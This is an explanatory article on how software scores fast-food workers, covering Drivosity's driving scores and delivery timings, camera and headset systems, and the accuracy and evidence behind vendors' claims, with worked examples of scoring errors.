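# How AI Systems Score Fast-Food Workers

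## What was reported in November 2026

Restaurant chains and their franchisees increasingly use software to score fast-food workers. A score is a number that a program calculates from recorded behaviour, such as how hard a delivery driver brakes or whether a drive-through worker says "thank you". Managers use it to judge a worker, a team or a restaurant. Scoring in pizza delivery goes back at least to 2018, and software vendors have advertised it. The practice became more widely known in late November 2026.

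Capital & Main, a nonprofit news outlet in California, published an article by the journalist Z Waite titled "Fast-Food Workers Face Growing AI Surveillance". Truthout republished it on 20 November as *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, and Fast Company carried it as "How fast-food workers are being ranked and reprimanded with AI". Waite (2026) claims that fast-food companies are turning workers' behaviour, from driving speed and the warmth of a greeting to time spent in the bathroom, into data that can "score, rank, discipline and manage employees". The trade site QSR Web summarised the article for restaurant operators in *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026). It named Domino's, Papa Johns and Burger King among the chains using or testing such tools, and added upselling (offering a customer a larger size, an extra item or a loyalty programme)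 to the list of things measured. It also reported that the resulting scores and rankings can affect workers' shifts, discipline and job security.

### Whose word the article rests on

The article opens with Corrin Kearney, who delivers pizzas for a Domino's in North Texas. A few months after Kearney started, the store asked them to install an app and keep it open throughout each shift. The app uses technology from Drivosity, a company in Orlando, Florida, that sells driver monitoring to pizza chains and their franchisees. Drivosity rates each driver's driving with a DriveScore from 0 to 100, and Kearney's store ranks the drivers on a leaderboard that their colleagues can see. Kearney says the store expects a score of at least about 85, and that drivers who stay below that get written up and eventually lose access to the Domino's system. Kearney is a better-placed witness than most because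 they are also a "driver captain" who has to write up other drivers, so they have both received the scores and acted on them.

Waite also quoted two outside critics. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group in Washington, called the scoring of warmth or friendliness "sort of pseudoscience" and warned that it could penalise workers for an accent or a disability. EPIC reposted the passage containing these remarks as *Fast Company: How fast-food workers are being ranked and reprimanded with AI* (2026). Alexandra Mateescu, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, said the companies use their workers as "guinea pigs".

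Domino's and Drivosity did not respond to Waite's requests for comment, so neither company confirmed or disputed what Kearney says about lockouts, or said how often they happen. Burger King had told Fortune (2026) in February that the key words its headset software picks out are "one of many signals to help managers understand service patterns".

Waite relies largely on Drivosity's website and promotional videos, in which franchise owners and managers praise the company, for what its product measures, and on Kearney for what a store does with the measurements. Neither source is neutral. Drivosity sells to restaurant owners and has an incentive to make its tracking sound precise, and Kearney is one driver at one store with a grievance. But the two sides agree on more than one might expect. A 2023 case study by CalAmp, which supplied Drivosity's tracking hardware, describes the same kind of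 score and promotes its display on 55-inch screens inside stores as a selling point.

CalAmp says that drivers who score 80 or below receive coaching, while Kearney puts the threshold at 85 and describes write-ups. Both accounts could easily be true, at different stores. It is well established that the scoring exists, but the evidence for the lockouts is a credible report from a single restaurant.

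That distinction is missing from some later coverage. In *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons*, a piece for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) wrote that "at Dominos" workers who drop below 85 face a reprimand, which presents one store's expectation as a rule for the whole chain. Wilkins, QSR Web and EPIC all worked from the Fast Company version of the same article, so the number of outlets that ran the story doesn't strengthen the evidence for it.

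CalAmp reported in 2023 that Drivosity, whose system Kearney describes, worked with three of the four largest pizza delivery brands in the United States and tracked 45,000 to 50,000 drivers in an average month.

### Whose car it is

Waite writes that Drivosity's HustleTime feature measures how fast employees walk from the store to their car and back, and how long they take to hand over the pizza. The car is the delivery driver's own, not that of a customer waiting in the car park for an order. Strictly, HustleTime records time intervals, such as the one between Drivosity's "accepting a delivery" and "leaving the store", rather than walking speed.

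Pizza delivery in the United States relies mainly on drivers' own cars. A Domino's driver advert copied on the job site refresh.cv requires applicants to have access to an insured vehicle they can use for deliveries, and to show proof of insurance. On its page for drivers, Drivosity argues that gentler driving will save them money on petrol, brakes and tyres, which it could do only for drivers who pay for these themselves. Some operators, however, own delivery vehicles.

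According to CalAmp's case study, employers cannot install tracking devices in their employees' cars, and this is a main reason restaurants adopted such tracking later than other industries that run vehicles. Drivosity put the device in the "car topper", the branded sign that a driver attaches to the roof with magnets at the start of a shift. Kearney's store used the driver's own phone.

### Who employs the workers and who buys the software

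"Domino's" can mean either the chain or one of its franchisees. Under franchising, a chain owns the brand, the recipes and the operating standards, and licenses them to franchisees, which are separate businesses that own and run restaurants under the brand and usually employ the staff. The advert on refresh.cv is for a job at a store that an independent franchisee owns and operates, and it lists three Domino's companies that are not the employer. A driver who says that Domino's disciplined them often means a local company with a different name.

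Franchisees also do much of the buying, at least for delivery. Team Cowabunga, which had 113 Domino's restaurants in Georgia, Alabama and South Carolina, installed Drivosity in 2018. According to its press release, *Domino's Franchise Reports Huge Reduction in Auto Incidents* (2019), it did so because delivery accidents and insurance claims were costing more and premiums were "skyrocketing". CalAmp explains that restaurants can face these costs even when drivers use their own cars, because a lawsuit after a serious crash may claim more than the driver's policy covers. Store owners therefore carry an extra policy, known as hired and non-owned auto insurance, for the remainder. They show the drivers' scores to insurers when they negotiate the price.

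Other Domino's franchisees use a different system, made by the camera company Netradyne. Netradyne (2026) announced in May that five independent Domino's operators were using it on more than 1,000 delivery vehicles. The first of them, RPM Pizza, had put more than 600 cameras into 51 stores. Netradyne scores driving out of 1,000 rather than 100, and RPM Pizza's goal for its fleet was 850. The franchisees' use of different scales is another reason to doubt claims of a single Domino's cut-off.

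At Burger King, by contrast, the chain itself introduced Patty, a voice assistant in restaurant workers' headsets, as part of a platform called BK Assistant. According to Fortune, the chain planned to make the platform available to all its US restaurants by the end of 2026. Finding out who is responsible for a score therefore means asking at least who chose the software and who decides what happens to a worker with a low score. In a franchise, these may be two different companies.

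### The work that the software records

Three kinds of job matter here, and in a small restaurant one person may do all of them in a shift.

Delivery drivers collect an order, take it to the customer, and return to check in for the next one. Between runs they often work indoors, and a system that tracks the car does not record that work. The duties in the refresh.cv advert include taking orders by phone and online, preparing and packing food, and distributing flyers along the delivery route.

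Drive-through staff use a headset to greet customers and take orders, may suggest an addition, and pass the food through a window. Nearly everything they do for the customer is speech that the headset already carries, so recording it requires no new hardware at the counter. Kitchen staff cook, assemble and pack. They say little to customers and stay in one place, so the obvious ways to measure their work are cameras and the restaurant's own order records. Wilkins mentions a system at Yum Brands, the parent of KFC, Taco Bell and Pizza Hut, that tracks spillage and kitchen efficiency.

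### From a recording to a decision

Researchers call all of this electronic performance monitoring, which means recording and assessing work by technical means such as cameras, microphones, location tracking or software. It is used far beyond fast food. A chart in Scientific American lists a dozen forms, most of them familiar from offices, such as keystroke logging, email tracking and keycards. In restaurants, an older form is the till. In a study for the research institute Cracked Labs, Christl examined software from Oracle, a large supplier to shops and restaurants, and found that an employer could rank waiting staff by tables turned over, average sales per guest, tips, and how often they came back late from a break.

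Whatever the job, a system of this kind gets from behaviour to consequence in five steps. In the case of a Drivosity driver they look like this:

1. A device makes a recording. The unit in the roof sign, or the phone, logs the car's position, speed and movement.
2. Software reduces the recording to a measure, meaning something it can count or time. One instance of harsh braking is a measure.
3. A formula combines the measures into a score. CalAmp describes a driver starting at 100 and losing points for speeding and for harsh braking, acceleration and cornering.
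4. Somebody sets a cut-off, the score below which a manager or the system acts: 80 in CalAmp's description, 85 at Kearney's store.
5. A manager, or the software by itself, makes a decision about the worker. CalAmp mentions coaching. Kearney mentions write-ups and lockouts.

The steps are best considered separately because they go wrong in different ways and different people can fix them. Kearney, for example, complained that drivers lose points for braking suddenly to avoid a collision. In such a case the recording and the measure are both accurate, since the car did stop hard, but the formula in the third step treats every hard stop as bad driving. The result is a wrong flag, a recorded fault where the worker did nothing wrong, and a more accurate sensor would not prevent it. The vendor could change the formula. Otherwise, a manager could ask the driver what happened before acting on the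 score, but this only helps if the manager has the time and authority to overrule it.

At a Burger King drive-through, the system records the conversation and measures whether certain phrases occur in it. A worker who said "thank you" while a lorry went past might get no credit for it. That error would occur at the first or second step, so changing the formula would not fix it.

The later steps also involve choices that the data don't determine, such as whether to set the cut-off at 85 or 80. CalAmp says that drivers who score 80 or below are more likely to have an accident, but the case study does not quantify the difference or compare these drivers with those who score 82.

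### Three techniques under one name

Vendors use the term "AI" for at least three techniques. The techniques fail for different reasons, so a buyer or a worker has different questions to ask about each.

The simplest technique applies fixed rules to sensor data. In CalAmp's case study, Drivosity's score starts at 100 and loses points for four kinds of fault, so a person with the readings and the list of deductions could work it out by hand. Drivosity nevertheless advertises "cutting edge GPS and AI", as Waite quotes, and its own site describes a patented system with a "unique scoring algorithm". Wilkins calls the system a "black box model". This looks wrong as a description of the technique, but it may be a fair description of a driver's experience, since Wilkins also reports employees saying that nobody explains the scores clearly, and the case study does not give the size of any deduction.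 When a simple rule is kept secret, the remedy is to publish it.

Patty combines speech recognition, which turns sound into text, with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of writing that can interpret and produce text. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI to Make Sure Human Employees Say 'Please' and 'Thank You'* describes the software transcribing drive-through conversations as they happen and checking them for phrases that the company has defined as friendly, such as "welcome to Burger King". Searching a transcript for a fixed phrase is easy, but engine noise, a cheap speaker and the wide range of accents make it harder to produce an accurate transcript. Tobin-Miyaji's warning about accents applies here. It would help a buyer to know how often the software makes transcription errors, and whether it makes more of them with some workers than others.

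The third technique is image recognition. Developers train a program on many example pictures until it can classify new ones, and then run it on video. Netradyne's cameras face the road and the driver, and its measures include distraction, missed stop signs and the distance to the car in front. A motion sensor couldn't reliably detect any of these, since a car that rolls smoothly past a stop sign produces no jolt. Video may also show a manager why a driver braked, which a reading from a roof sign does not. But the driver has a camera pointed at their face, often in their own car, and the program can make mistakes, such as classifying a glance at a mirror as inattention.

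Products can combine these techniques. Chang (2024), on the labour-law blog OnLabor, described a system called Riley at KFC, Taco Bell and Dairy Queen that collected audio and video, recorded how often employees offered a larger size or a loyalty programme, and scored each employee's performance. A worker who disputes a score from such a product first has to find out which recording it came from.

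## Scoring how a delivery driver drives

The data used to score a delivery driver mostly records how the car moved. Drivosity's DriveScore is the best-documented score of this kind in fast food, but the company withholds much of what a driver would need to check a score.

Drivosity started in 2015. According to Drivosity's *About Us*, its founders wanted to offset the rising costs of food delivery as insurance was getting more expensive. So their intended customer was the restaurant owner, who pays the premiums. In July 2019 Drivosity (2019) announced that it had installed its system in more than 1,000 Papa Johns restaurants. Mike Nettles, the chain's chief operating and growth officer, said Papa Johns wanted faster deliveries, safer drivers and a more transparent service for customers. At Domino's, a franchisee called Team Cowabunga, rather than the chain, announced its results a month later.

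CalAmp cites US government figures showing that 60 "driver/sales workers" died in driving incidents in 2019, and another 940 had injuries that kept them off work. This category covers fast-food delivery drivers.

### The roof sign and the phone

The GPS unit usually sits inside the sign on the car's roof, where, according to Drivosity, it gathers the data and calculates the DriveScore. Scott Tanis, a Drivosity executive, told CalAmp that drivers sometimes throw the signs "against the wall" and don't always mount them the same way round. Because a motion sensor can distinguish braking from cornering only by the direction of the change in movement, the unit first has to work out which way the car is facing. If it got the direction wrong, it could record a sharp turn as hard braking. Tanis says the unit calibrates quickly enough to start tracking as the car leaves the store.

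Drivosity also sells a small magnetic tracker for bicycles and for cars that can't carry a sign, and it can wire a unit into a company-owned vehicle. According to Drivosity's *For Business*, it offers this range so that drivers "do not need to use their personal cell phones for tracking". On its page for drivers, Drivosity also says that its technology doesn't require a personal phone or data plan. Yet Waite reported that Corrin Kearney's store uses an app on the driver's own phone.

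Both accounts may be accurate. The web pages are undated, so Drivosity may have added the app after writing them. A store may also prefer an app because there is no hardware to buy or replace. A driver who objects to using their own phone can still point out to the manager that Drivosity sells alternatives.

The choice of device may also affect the score. A phone can slide across a seat, or the driver may pick it up, and neither movement is evidence of how the car is moving. *Smartphone-based Hard Braking Events Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* describes how Google researchers trained a machine-learning model to detect hard braking from phone sensors, using trips on which the phone and the vehicle's own sensors recorded at the same time. Drivosity doesn't publish a comparison of phone and roof-sign scores for the same trips, so a store that uses both can't assume that an 85 from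 one equals an 85 from the other.

### From a movement to an event

DriveScore detects three of its four behaviours (hard braking, hard acceleration and hard cornering) with a sensor that measures how quickly the car's speed or direction is changing. The software records an event when the reading passes a threshold. Engineers usually state the threshold in g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object, about 9.8 metres per second squared.

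Drivosity doesn't publish its thresholds. CalAmp says Drivosity based its choice of behaviours on a 2009 study by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. CalAmp mentions a figure of 0.30 g for cornering, but only when describing that study.

Other organisations do publish their thresholds for hard braking, and they differ. Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* gives 0.3 g. DriveScore's *How can I improve my score*, a help page for an unrelated app with the same name as Drivosity's score, gives about 0.33 g. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, used 0.45 g. A driver who brakes evenly from 30 miles per hour to a standstill in four seconds decelerates at about 0.34 g, which would be recorded as a fault by Tesla and the other DriveScore but not by Yang and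 colleagues.

Cornering is just as sensitive. On a tight turn with a radius of 10 metres, a car reaches 0.30 g at about 12 miles per hour and 0.42 g, the cornering threshold in the unrelated app, at a little over 14. A driver who turns into a block of flats two miles per hour faster could therefore lose a clean trip.

To detect speeding, the software takes the car's position from GPS, finds the road on a digital map, and compares the car's speed with the posted limit. The result can be wrong if the map is out of date or the software places the car on a neighbouring road. Yang and colleagues took the limits from Google Maps and the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap, and counted speeding only above a margin of 10 miles per hour. Drivosity advertises a "unique speed limit validation process" that it says guarantees a fair evaluation, but it doesn't explain what the process checks or how far over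 the limit a driver can go before losing points.

### From events to a number

CalAmp's description of the last step, a starting score of 100 less deductions, leaves out

- how many points each event costs, and whether a violent stop costs more than a firm one;
- whether the formula allows for the length of the trip;
- how the scores for single trips combine into the figure that a manager compares with a cut-off.

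Patents are public, so a buyer or worker could ask Drivosity for the number of the patent it advertises and look up the method.

The technique doesn't require this secrecy. Tesla's *Safety Score* sets out the company's whole formula, including a constant given to eight decimal places. A driver who thinks a score is wrong can work through it, as can a journalist or a lawyer, though few drivers will. Momentum IoT's *How a Driver Score is calculated* gives a much simpler formula. A driver starts with one point for every mile driven and loses points for each event, such as a hard stop. The score is the percentage of points left, so a hard stop lowers it less on a long drive than on a short one.

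### A worked example

Kearney complains that drivers lose points for braking to avoid a collision or accelerating quickly to join a motorway. An invented formula helps to test this complaint. Suppose a trip starts at 100 and loses 4 points for every hard event. The 4 is made up and is not an estimate of Drivosity's deduction.

On a quiet suburban trip, the driver brakes firmly once, at a traffic light, and scores 96. On another trip, the same driver accelerates hard to merge onto a motorway, makes an emergency stop when a car pulls out, and takes two tight turns. Those four events lower the score to 84. The store's cut-off in this example is 85, the figure Kearney gives. The emergency stop prevented a crash but also took the driver below the cut-off, since the score would have been 88 without it.

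The complaint holds for a single trip, but whether it holds over a longer period depends on how the software combines trips. If the driver makes 15 trips in a shift, 14 of them like the quiet one, the average is 95.2 and the emergency hardly shows. Other companies rely on this effect. eDriving's *How is the FICO® Safe Driving Score calculated?*, a support page for Amazon delivery drivers, describes a score shown as a rolling seven-day average. Cobra's *How is my driving score calculated* tells drivers that an uncommon event, such as braking hard for an object in the road, won't significantly affect the result. The Personal, an insurer, gives much the same answer in *Frequently asked questions about Ajusto* and also lets customers delete a limited number of trips. Drivosity could adopt any of these methods, and may already average scores in some way, but it doesn't tell drivers whether it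 does.

Averaging corrects much less for the merge and the tight turns, because they are part of the route. A driver whose deliveries all involve that motorway and those two turns would score 88 on every trip, even without an emergency, while a colleague on the quiet side of town would score 96. The leaderboard would show an 8-point gap between two people who may drive equally well, and more data would only make the gap look more certain.

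### How much of hard braking belongs to the road

Research from Google gives this point some support. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared the rate of hard braking on stretches of road in California and Virginia with ten years of police crash records. They counted braking as hard if the vehicle slowed at more than 3 metres per second squared (about 0.31 g), according to Google's summary of the work. Roads with more hard braking also had more crashes, even after the researchers allowed for the type of road, the number of lanes and whether it had ramps.

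That result partly supports Drivosity, because it links hard braking to real danger. But the study measured how dangerous places are. At one motorway merge in California, where traffic joining from one ramp and traffic leaving by another have to cross within about 100 metres, drivers braked hard at roughly 70 times the average rate for the state's freeways, and the police recorded more than 80 crashes in ten years. The junction's layout is a more likely explanation than a concentration of bad drivers. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) states in its summary that the results don't support conclusions about how risky a person's driving is independently of location.

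A driver on a route like that faces more danger than colleagues elsewhere, and on a score that ignores location would also be marked as the more dangerous driver. (The study concerns braking. Kearney's complaint about merging is about acceleration, which Li and colleagues did not measure, though they did find higher crash rates on stretches with ramps.)

One remedy is to compare drivers with others on the same road. *DRIVE 101* (2021), a paper by KeepTruckin, which sells tracking to vehicle fleets, describes judging a hard stop against typical driving on that stretch. If most drivers brake hard at a junction, a hard stop there is weak evidence about the driver. KeepTruckin used data from hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Drivosity's 45,000 to 50,000 drivers a month might be enough to make this comparison on the roads around busy stores, but the company doesn't claim to do so.

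Some emergency stops are partly the driver's fault, which is a fair reason not to excuse them all. A driver who follows too closely will have to brake hard more often, and each stop will feel justified at the time. If the software removed every event that a driver could explain, it would lose some of its best evidence of risky driving.

It is better to judge drivers by patterns over weeks and give little weight to any one event. By CalAmp's own account of the NHTSA study, unsafe drivers are about twice as likely as others to brake harshly. If one driver in ten is unsafe and unsafe drivers brake hard exactly twice as often, they make only about 18% of all hard stops, so a manager who writes somebody up after one hard stop would usually have picked a safe driver.

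### What Drivosity and its favourable drivers reply

Drivosity has not replied to Kearney directly, but it defends its system in general terms on its page for drivers. It says experienced drivers feel that the system "levels the playing field", because a store that looks only at delivery times rewards people who speed. It also says that aggressive driving saves only about 90 seconds, because of traffic lights and stop signs. According to the company, some managers have found that more than half of the public complaints they receive about reckless delivery drivers are unfounded, and the recordings can clear the driver. Critics of these systems tend to leave out that the data can protect drivers as well as get them written up.

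The page also carries favourable testimonials from five drivers. Debbie, who has driven for Domino's for three years, reports scoring 100 every day. Yeimy, another Domino's driver, learned from the system that they were cornering too hard and got into the habit of slowing down. Mayrim, who drives for Papa Johns, no longer feels rushed. The accounts are believable, and Yeimy's describes what a safety score should do, which is reveal a habit that the driver hadn't noticed and can change.

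However, Drivosity chose these drivers, and none of them mentions an emergency stop, a motorway merge or a write-up. Debbie's perfect record shows only that a score of 100 is possible on the roads Debbie drives. At least one testimonial also looks exaggerated. Dutches, a Domino's driver of nine years, describes spending $60 a day on petrol before Drivosity and $45 every two or three days since. That would save roughly $190 to $225 over a five-day week, but Drivosity says drivers report saving $20 to $40 a week.

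### The claimed fall in accidents

Team Cowabunga announced in August 2019 that its "delivery driver safety incidents" had fallen by 69% since it brought in Drivosity in 2018. This is the most specific safety claim for DriveScore from a named customer, but the press release doesn't give enough detail to assess it. It doesn't define an incident, give the number of incidents before or after, date the two periods, or mention any comparable restaurants without the system.

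The missing numbers matter because some of Team Cowabunga's improvement might have happened without Drivosity. Accidents vary from year to year partly by chance, so a bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one, whatever the owner buys. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Owners tend to buy safety systems after a bad year, and Team Cowabunga installed Drivosity when its accident costs were rising.

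How much of a fall could be luck depends on the number of incidents. A fall from 13 serious crashes to 4 and a fall from 452 minor claims to 140 are both 69%. Luck could account for a good part of the first but hardly for the second, because chance alone typically moves a total of several hundred claims a year by only about 5%. The larger figures are plausible. CalAmp describes another franchisee whose claims fell from four per store a year to under one, and at four claims per store, Team Cowabunga's 113 stores would have 452 a year.

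If the numbers really were that large, chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The scores may have caused it, but so could new hiring rules, the departure of a few bad drivers, or a greater reluctance to report a scraped bumper once management was watching. The obvious comparison would have been with other Domino's stores in the same states over the same months.

A case on Drivosity's page for businesses is much more vulnerable to this problem. A franchisee with more than 50 restaurants had two claims of at least $1 million each in one year, after which only one insurer would offer it a quote. It adopted Drivosity, took six insurers on tours of its stores, and saved $550,000 on premiums over two years. Claims of that size are rare, so the next year would very likely have been better even without Drivosity. The starting price was also abnormal, because only one insurer was quoting.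 The insurers' interest is some evidence for the system, because they were risking their own money. But the franchisee introduced competition, store tours and the data at the same time, so the case doesn't show which of them lowered the premiums.

Drivosity claims more broadly that it can reduce accidents "by as much as 90%" when businesses use DriveScore properly. That figure describes the best result any customer has had, so the typical reduction could be 60%, 10% or none. A customer with only a few accidents a year could reach 90% by luck. Drivosity also cites a figure of "up to 85%" for gamified telematics in general, which it attributes to the National Safety Council, a US safety organisation, without naming a report. HTH, which makes Drivosity's roof signs, advertises a maximum of 75% for the same product in *Drive Smarter, Deliver Excellence with Drivosity*.

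Drivosity also claims that by the end of the first day, most customers see scores improve enough to reduce the risk of an accident "by as much as 450 times". Dividing a risk by 450 removes 99.8% of it. The claim is hard to take seriously, because if most restaurants achieved that on the first day, the best result should be higher than 90%.

### Independent studies of driver feedback

Studies from outside the pizza business report smaller effects. *One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (September 2026) evaluated written feedback for drivers in the United Kingdom and Nigeria. In the larger of its two evaluations, 54 drivers received daily tips and weekly reports, and their unsafe events fell 19.4%, from 1.44 to 1.16 per kilometre. Forty-three of the drivers improved. Like Team Cowabunga's figure, this result lacks a parallel control group, but the researchers acknowledge this and publish the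 numbers behind the percentage.

The trial that Yang and colleagues published in April 2026 is much stronger evidence about cause and effect. The researchers randomly assigned 240 Ohio drivers aged 16 or 17, who had all recently received a traffic citation, to three equal groups and put the same tracking device in every car. In the first group, the device recorded silently. In the second, it gave the teenagers audible alerts, summaries after each trip and a report every two weeks, which included how their score compared with other participants' scores. The third group received the same feedback, and their parents also received the reports, a 50-minute training session on how to discuss driving without passing judgement, a follow-up session and an online guide.

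Over six months and about 160,000 trips, feedback alone reduced the rate of risky events (hard braking, sudden acceleration and speeding combined) by an estimated 2%, with a margin of error from 26% fewer events to 31% more. The share of miles that the teenagers spent speeding fell by 36%. When parents were also trained, risky events fell by 32% and the share of miles spent speeding fell by 46%.

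Delivery drivers differ from the teenagers with citations in the study. They are usually older, drive the same few square miles every day and may lose a job over a low score, so feedback could well have a larger effect on them. But the feedback-only group received something close to what DriveScore provides, including a comparison with other drivers but no coaching, and its risky events did not clearly fall. If the result carries over to delivery drivers, a restaurant that puts up the 55-inch screen but skips the coaching conversations would be leaving out the part that works. A manager would also need to hold those conversations the way the parents learned to, which is very different from writing a driver up.

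Both studies counted risky events instead of crashes, because crashes are too rare to measure among a few dozen or a few hundred drivers. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, a trial protocol, even defines crash risk in the first two months after licensing as the number of hard-braking events per 100 miles. That is reasonable for research in which nobody's job depends on the result. It is less safe once the count has consequences for drivers, because they then have a reason to lower the count, even in ways that don't lower the risk. For example, a driver who speeds through an amber light to avoid a hard stop protects their DriveScore but makes a crash more likely.

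The evidence is somewhat more encouraging for people who drive for work. Yang and colleagues note that earlier feedback systems have reduced risky driving among commercial drivers, while results with teenagers have been mixed. One of the two works they cite for this is a 2022 randomised trial from Iran, which also compared drivers with their peers and whose title describes the comparison as "non-punitive".

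## Timing the driver's steps outside the car

DriveScore covers only the driving. For the rest of a delivery, Drivosity sells HustleTime, a set of three timings in its DrivosityEDGE product. The company launched DrivosityEDGE during the Covid-19 pandemic, when home delivery was growing quickly and many drivers were new to the job. *Drivosity Supports Drive Toward Home Delivery*, the launch announcement in QSR Magazine, says the product breaks trips into "measurable scores" and uses gamification much as Drivosity already did for safe driving.

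### What the three timings include

Drivosity defines them as follows:

- Seatbelt Time runs from accepting a delivery to leaving the store.
- At-The-Door Time is the time the driver spends at the customer's location.
- Lot Time is the time the driver takes to return to the store and check in after completing a delivery.

These intervals can include much more than the two walks and the handover that Waite describes. Seatbelt Time starts when the driver accepts the delivery, so it includes any wait for a pizza that is still in the oven. It also includes loading the bag and pulling out of the parking space.

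Lot Time is the least clear of the three. The name suggests the walk in from the car park, but the definition, taken literally, covers the time from when the driver completes the delivery, which includes the whole drive back. A buyer should ask Drivosity whether the drive counts, because if it does, a driver could shorten Lot Time by speeding.

### How software detects the start and the end

Drivosity says its GPS technology tracks the stages of a delivery automatically, so drivers don't have to press anything when they arrive or leave. It doesn't publish its method, but any system of this kind can record an arrival or departure when the device crosses a geofence, which is a boundary drawn on a map. It can also check whether the device has stopped moving.

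Yum Connect, a company in Louisville, Kentucky, owns a patent for a similar tracker invented by Sankaran, Buettner and colleagues (2023). The application, *Methods and Systems for Detecting Delivery Trip Events* (2022), describes a "pre-delivery" period between dispatch and the start of the trip, and a "post-delivery" period between the end of the trip and cashing out. These are close to Seatbelt Time and the shorter version of Lot Time. Movement, a geofence or the driver's own input can mark where each period begins and ends. In one version, the device takes a reading every half second on the road but only every five seconds before and after the trip, when it is mostly still. The slower rate saves data, but it could make the recorded start and end of a period each wrong by up to five seconds. According to the application, bouncing signals can also make a stationary device appear to move.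 If the software mistook this for the car setting off, it would end the stop too early.

A tracker in the car's roof sign can record how long the car stood outside a block of flats, but not whether the driver was walking, waiting for a lift or chatting. A phone can separate some of these because the driver carries it. *How Trip Inferences and Machine Learning Optimize Delivery Times on Uber Eats* (Waliany, Kang and colleagues, 2018) describes how Uber used phone signals to infer when couriers were parking, walking or waiting, and to estimate the average time in each state for a particular restaurant.

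A phone's built-in geofencing is much too coarse to time a driver's short walk between the car and the store. Android Developers' *Create and monitor geofences* recommends a radius of at least 100 to 150 metres, which would normally put the store, the car park and the whole walk inside one circle. Alerts usually arrive within two minutes, but they average two to three minutes when Android limits an app running in the background, and can take up to six if the phone has been still for a long time. An app that times such a walk would have to log positions continuously instead. This may be why Corrin Kearney's store wants the app open for the whole shift, though neither the store nor Drivosity has given a reason.

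Other systems rely on the driver pressing a button. Granbury Solutions' *Dr!ve Overview* describes a restaurant delivery app that lets the driver mark an order as "Arrive" within a quarter of a mile of the house. At 30 miles per hour, that is up to half a minute before the car gets there.

### How large the error is

In *A comparative analysis of positioning errors in 4G and 5G smartphones*, Zhong, Wray and colleagues (2026) had 27 research assistants carry several devices around a Canadian university campus in the summers of 2022 and 2023. In the open, the median error was 3.2 metres for the 4G phones and 2.0 metres for the 5G phones. Between buildings, it was 5.0 metres for 4G and 3.4 metres for 5G. The 4G phones were the assistants' own and the 5G phones ran on a private network, so the 4G figures are probably the safer guide to a driver's phone. Some errors were much larger than the median,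 and the standard deviation for 4G phones between buildings was 9.6 metres.

Suppose a driver walks 30 metres from the store to the car at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary pace. The walk takes 21 seconds. If the software misplaces the start or end of the walk by 5 metres, its timing is off by 3.6 seconds, or 17%. Two drivers who walked at the same speed could appear 7 seconds apart if the error lengthened one time and shortened the other.

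As with DriveScore, averaging reduces only errors that vary from trip to trip. Over 15 deliveries, a typical random error of 17% falls to about 4%, but errors caused by the store's walls remain because the walls are in the same place every evening.

Parking has a larger effect on the recorded time. A driver who parks 30 metres further away walks an extra 60 metres there and back, which takes 43 seconds and doubles the recorded time even when the equipment works correctly. This will happen on most trips during the busy part of the evening, when the near spaces are full.

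In the promotional videos that Waite describes, restaurant owners and managers praise HustleTime for tracking workers "down to the second". GPS isn't accurate enough to time a single walk that precisely. An error of 3.6 seconds is only 3% of, say, a two-minute Seatbelt Time, which is good enough for most purposes. Treating the full two minutes as a measure of the driver's effort would be a more serious mistake.

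### Delays that the driver does not control

Drivosity describes HustleTime as tracking moments that drivers "control". But on its page for drivers, the company says that customers who can follow the delivery on a map are more likely to be ready, which reduces the time at the door. If so, customers control some of that time.

The table lists common causes of delay and what a fair comparison between drivers would do about each.

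| Cause | Timing it lengthens | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| The kitchen finishes the order late | Seatbelt Time | Start the clock when the order is ready |
| Stairs or a slow lift | At-The-Door Time | Compare with earlier deliveries to the same building |
| The customer is slow to answer | At-The-Door Time | Use the driver's median, so that a few long waits count for little |
| Rain, snow or ice | All three | Compare only drivers who worked the same shift |
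| A full car park | Seatbelt Time and Lot Time | Compare the same store at the same hour, or reserve spaces for drivers |
| A disability or injury | All three | Agree an individual standard with the driver and leave them out of any ranking |

The first adjustment should be the easiest, because Drivosity already sells a dashboard that separates production time, driver preparation time, drive time and time at the door, so a manager can see whether the kitchen caused a delay. The accuracy of these times still depends on kitchen staff marking orders as ready at the right moment, and staff have an incentive to mark them early if anyone times them too.

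Comparing deliveries to the same building is harder. Uber's work suggests that software can estimate typical times for a place, and a pizza store covers a small area, so it would soon have plenty of data on a large block of flats. But it might deliver to a particular house only twice a year. For those addresses, the store probably can't do better than a rough time allowance based on the floor or type of building.

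Disability is the hardest case. If a driver with a bad knee takes 30 seconds over each 30-metre walk, and a delivery involves four such walks, they lose about 34 seconds on each delivery. A monthly average would reliably put them behind equally diligent colleagues. The software cannot detect the reason, so the driver has to give a manager private medical information to get a fair comparison.

### Drivosity's productivity figures

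Drivosity claims that DrivosityEDGE cuts customers' waits by an average of five minutes and extended stops by up to 18%. It also claims that drivers complete "up to 12-24% more deliveries per hour". More deliveries can mean more tips, and the company says happy customers usually tip better. The tracking also has a safety use. A display in the store flags drivers who have stopped for a long time, and Drivosity says its location sharing has helped save drivers who couldn't call for help because of a medical condition or an armed robbery.

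Drivosity cites no study for the productivity figures. It doesn't say how many stores they come from, over what period, or what happened at similar stores without the product. "Up to 12-24%" is also hard to interpret, since a maximum can't be a range. In its pandemic announcement, Drivosity argues that faster delivery satisfies customers, which then leads to higher tips, but it gives no data for either step.

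Walking faster could not produce gains of this size. For easy arithmetic, this example assumes that a driver makes three deliveries an hour, or one every 20 minutes. Each delivery includes four walks of 30 metres, which take 86 seconds in total. Running them at double the speed would save 43 seconds per delivery and increase deliveries by less than 4%. A 12% increase requires saving more than two minutes per delivery, and a 24% increase requires almost four.

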